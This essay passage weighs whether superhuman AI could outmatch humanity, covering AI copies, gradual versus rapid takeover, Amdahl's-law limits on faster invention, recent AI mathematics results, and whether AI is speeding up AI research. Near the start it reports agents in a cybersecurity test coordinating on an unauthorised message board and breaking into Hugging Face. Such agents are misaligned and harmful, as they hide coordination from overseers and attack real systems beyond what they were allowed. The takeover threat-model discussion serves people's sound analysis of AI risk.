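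An AI could also supply some of the numbers itself by running many copies. In work that consists of thinking or talking, a copy is as good as another recruit. A canvasser who has back-to-back ten-minute conversations can talk to 48 people in an eight-hour day. A thousand copies of a chatbot working around the clock could talk to 144,000 people a day, if that many were willing.

Copies can also coordinate without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

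There is slight evidence that a team of able people performs better than the sum of their individual contributions. In an Israeli study that Graham describes, officers ranked tank crews of three high scorers above what the members' individual scores would predict. Graham and colleagues found no such extra benefit in their American crews, where the effects of the two men's ability added up.

But copies have the same weaknesses. In two of Payne's games, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. An enemy who found a trick like that could use it against every copy.

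Copies can't replace tanks, fuel or territory either. They run in data centres, which need electricity and which an enemy can bomb. Until an AI controls factories and robots, it needs people to supply and protect it, and whether they do depends on how much access and trust they give it. Allies might provide both. In the game Diplomacy, players usually trust a neighbour less as its army grows, but o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it was powerful.

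Grace says superhuman AI might take control either by destroying humanity rapidly or by gradually gaining power and resources. Humanity's superior numbers are a better defence against a rapid attack than a gradual takeover. An AI that took the gradual route could avoid fighting until it had the factories and allies it needed, but people would also have longer to notice and stop it.

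## Would a more capable mind speed up invention?

AI has already sped up invention in mathematics. Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled several problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer. But most inventions also require experiments, materials and other people's permission, and faster thinking does much less to reduce the time these take. Technology research is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and how quickly a machine could use it depends on how much of the work is thinking.

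### Three results from late 2026

In 1859, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the points at which a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use those points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so he published only code, about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

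The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, lists the conditions the proof had to meet. The formal statement had to mean the same as Riemann's. The code had to compile without errors, which dozens of people confirmed, and it had to prove that exact statement rather than a similar one. The proof also couldn't rely on a bug in the checking software, so people ran it through several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false argument. So the hypothesis is proved, although mathematicians may need years to understand why the argument works.

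Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis without AI, and another mathematician released it on the same day. Torres reports that within hours, readers using AI models were pointing out problems in it.

A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a type of puzzle called 3-SAT. One example is choosing which of *n* people to invite to a dinner. Each condition lists three wishes, such as "Ann comes, Bob comes, or Carl stays away", and the guest list has to grant at least one of them. There are 2ⁿ possible guest lists. In 1999, two computer scientists proposed that every method of solving such puzzles takes at least 2^(*cn*) time, for some *c* above zero, so that each extra guest multiplies the time by a fixed amount.

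The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's faster method in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post. Apart from some smaller factors, its running time is

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)).

The O hides a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below any *c*, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is about 0.97*n* for a million guests and still 0.67*n* for 10³⁰ guests. The hypothesis's failure matters a great deal to computer scientists because they had derived many other results from it, but it probably has no practical use in planning a dinner. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

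In September, OpenAI settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to design aircraft and forecast the weather. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that smooth motion in a fluid can break down, with speeds growing to infinity in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

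Credit for the result is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on a related problem, alleges that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning which method they were using. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reported. OpenAI says it began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the agents might have taken longer than 88 hours without any help, because the rumour was a useful hint about where to spend millions of dollars.

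Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the Navier–Stokes proof by far the most important that an AI had produced, provided it held up. The Riemann proof arrived about ten weeks later, and on the same day Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes that needs no outside force.

### Why mathematics came first

In all of these fields, thought is the main input and a computer can check the answer. Mathematicians, for example, don't need a laboratory, and the proof assistant Lean can check a proof that no person has read.

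An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if its ideas are cheap to check. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. Suppose an AI's ideas are right one time in ten. If a computer can check each idea for a dollar, a right answer costs $10 on average. If each idea needs a $10 million clinical trial, a working drug costs $100 million on average.

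Automatic checking also makes the skill easier to train by reinforcement learning, whereas no existing program can grade a new theory of ageing within a second.

The Riemann proof took more human help than most of the October results. According to Torres, Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompt that was enough for most of OpenAI's solutions. But the proof also suggests an advantage over human mathematicians. One number theorist observed that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and very few people could know all of that well enough to combine it.

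Experts had not expected progress to be this fast. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. It was evidently possible to be much better at mathematics than the best humans, and nobody had a good way to measure how much better beforehand.

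Williams takes seriously the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. That would fit the training experiments, in which practice at mathematics helped with some subjects much more than others. But an AI that was brilliant only at mathematics and programming could still speed up parts of many other sciences, and the overall effect on invention would depend partly on how large those parts are.

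### When thinking is only part of the work

Let *p* be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and suppose that thinking becomes *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when part of it is sped up. If thinking takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the original time, so it goes about twice as fast.

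| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Once the thinking behind an invention is 100 times faster, further speed hardly matters unless thinking was nearly all of the work. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing and approval took until December. A mind that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days.

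Scientists who use AI report something similar on a smaller scale. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would let someone with a 45-hour week do 18% more work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. As some stages of research get easier, the delays move to later ones, such as testing ideas and checking results. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less with laboratory work. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold discovery back.

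These are people's own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, took part in the study. In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to an AI. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests with corrections or further questions, which takes up some of the time that AI saves. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. That is a forecast by people who had signed up for a special research plan, so it isn't much evidence that discovery has sped up.

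A laboratory with a growing backlog of ideas could make better discoveries without running more experiments, if it could tell which ideas were best. Suppose it can test ten ideas a year, and the quality of its ideas follows a bell curve. The best ten of 20 ideas are on average 0.8 standard deviations better than a typical idea, while the best ten of 1,000 are 2.7 standard deviations better. If the laboratory's judgement of its ideas had a correlation of only 0.5 with their true quality, those advantages would fall by half, to 0.4 and 1.3.

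### What limits the returns to intelligence

The bottleneck formula treats everything except thinking as fixed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that this is roughly right at first and becomes less so with time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks what would still hold it back:

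- Cells grow and machines run at their own speed.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists are very clever, but they can't choose between theories without results from larger accelerators.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow things down, as with clinical trials.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

Amodei expects these factors to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve in the short run. He thinks a clever enough mind can find ways around many of them over time, for example by designing an experiment on cells in a dish to replace one on live animals. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

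This is a tenfold speed-up. By the formula, it is possible only if thinking now takes at least 90% of the time or AI also shortens the rest. Biologists spend far more than a tenth of their time waiting for experiments and trials, so Amodei's prediction depends on AI shortening those too.

Better ideas can do that to some extent. Amodei notes that trials often take long because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Let *d* be a drug's benefit in standard deviations. A trial with the usual statistical standards needs about

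16/*d*²

patients in each group. For a weak drug, with a *d* of 0.2, that is 400 patients. A drug four times as effective needs only 25. But if the researchers want to know whether patients are still alive after five years, the trial takes at least five years however good the drug is, unless someone finds an earlier sign that predicts survival.

Grace is less hopeful about how long the gains would last. In one of her scenarios, AI brings a brief golden age of science before the easy discoveries run out again. Progress is extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she gives medicine as an example of a field where it wasn't.

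### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is a good test of these ideas because it consists largely of mathematics and programming, where AI is strongest, but also needs experiments that use scarce and expensive computing power. It matters for Chalmers's argument too, since designing AI is the most obvious candidate for a capacity that amplifies itself.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

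The 88% doesn't measure how much time people spent. If a programmer used to spend a day on each change and now spends five minutes approving it, that change still counts as one that needed a person. But if people have to understand every change before the next one can start, the work can't go much faster than they can read.

About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, even though they seem to conflict. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying it. The situation may also have changed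 between the two statements, and Kavukcuoglu has reasons to describe AI favourably because his company sells it.

To get around the shortage of computing power, AI needs to choose better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming throughout. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so ten months earlier it was about a quarter that of the best human attempts.

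To see what such a gain could be worth, suppose that thinking and experiments each take half of a project's time. Thinking 100 times faster doubles the project's speed. If better choices also cut the time for experiments by a factor of 2.3, the speed-up is

1 / (0.5/2.3 + 0.5/100) ≈ 4.5.

At that point, better judgement helps far more than extra speed. Thinking another ten times faster would raise the speedup from 4.5 to only about 4.6, whereas cutting the experiments needed by another factor of 2.3 would raise it to about 10. Real projects may gain less. Eight tasks are a small sample, and judgement that works on small experiments may fail on the enormous training runs that companies can afford only a few times a year.

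Progress itself also appears to have accelerated. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). METR calculated from the data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR notes in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

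More computing power is unlikely to explain all of this. Under a simple scaling law, the loss falls by the same percentage each time computing power is multiplied by a given amount. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow by 4⁷, or about 16,000 times, a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast. Better training methods or better data must therefore have contributed, unless the models saw more text resembling OpenAI's code.

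But people could have found those improvements without much help from AI. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that the company did not think they had started. Even if loss falls seven times faster, useful abilities may not grow seven times faster, because a drop in loss, like a point on a benchmark, has no fixed value.

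There is good evidence that AI can do important parts of AI research and some evidence that the field is moving faster, but the evidence that the first causes the second is weaker. Researchers could test this by giving similar teams the same computing power and different amounts of AI help, then comparing how much their models improved. Williams thinks the mathematics behind the Riemann proof resembles the work of making AI models more capable, but adds that nobody knows whether the proof is a sign of faster progress to come.

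### One genius or a hundred thousand people

Grace gives the Manhattan Project as an example of something one somewhat superhuman machine couldn't match. Building the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on the project. Grace writes that anyone who expects one slightly superhuman mind to make even better weapons is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. She finds it plausible that a few particular people kept the project from taking twice as much work, but thinks they were more likely to be managers than scientists.

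She allows for exceptions in fields where achievements depend on a few exceptional people, or where few people work on a problem. Mathematics is often like that. Few mathematicians spend their careers on a single famous problem, so an AI has fewer people to outdo there than in designing aircraft or drugs.

But AI agents can also work in large numbers, as they did on the Navier–Stokes proof. If 10,000 agents had all worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, as many as 440 mathematicians work in a year at 2,000 hours each. We don't know how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's.

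On the same measure, a hundred thousand people working for three years put in 300,000 working years. A million agents running day and night would reach that total in 25 days. Whether anyone can run a million agents depends on computing power and money, and whether it is worth doing depends on how well they divide the work. In OpenAI's account, the agents did the mathematics, but people decided where to concentrate them. Different groups of agents tried to prove and to disprove the same claim, so some were bound to be on the wrong side. After about 100 agents solved a simpler problem, for a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours, OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group.

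More agents don't always help, since some steps can't start until others have finished, and copies of one model may all overlook the same idea. The bottleneck formula applies to a population as well as to a single mind. Most people on the Manhattan Project built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. A million AIs might have designed the bomb in a few weeks, but they would still have had to wait for the uranium and plutonium.

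A population of AIs would therefore be most dangerous, at least at first, when its inventions needed little besides thought and computing power. For example, an attacker can exploit the weaknesses that AI found in widely used cryptography without building a factory. To make a new physical weapon, an AI would need materials, equipment and tests, and the people who controlled those could notice what it was doing.
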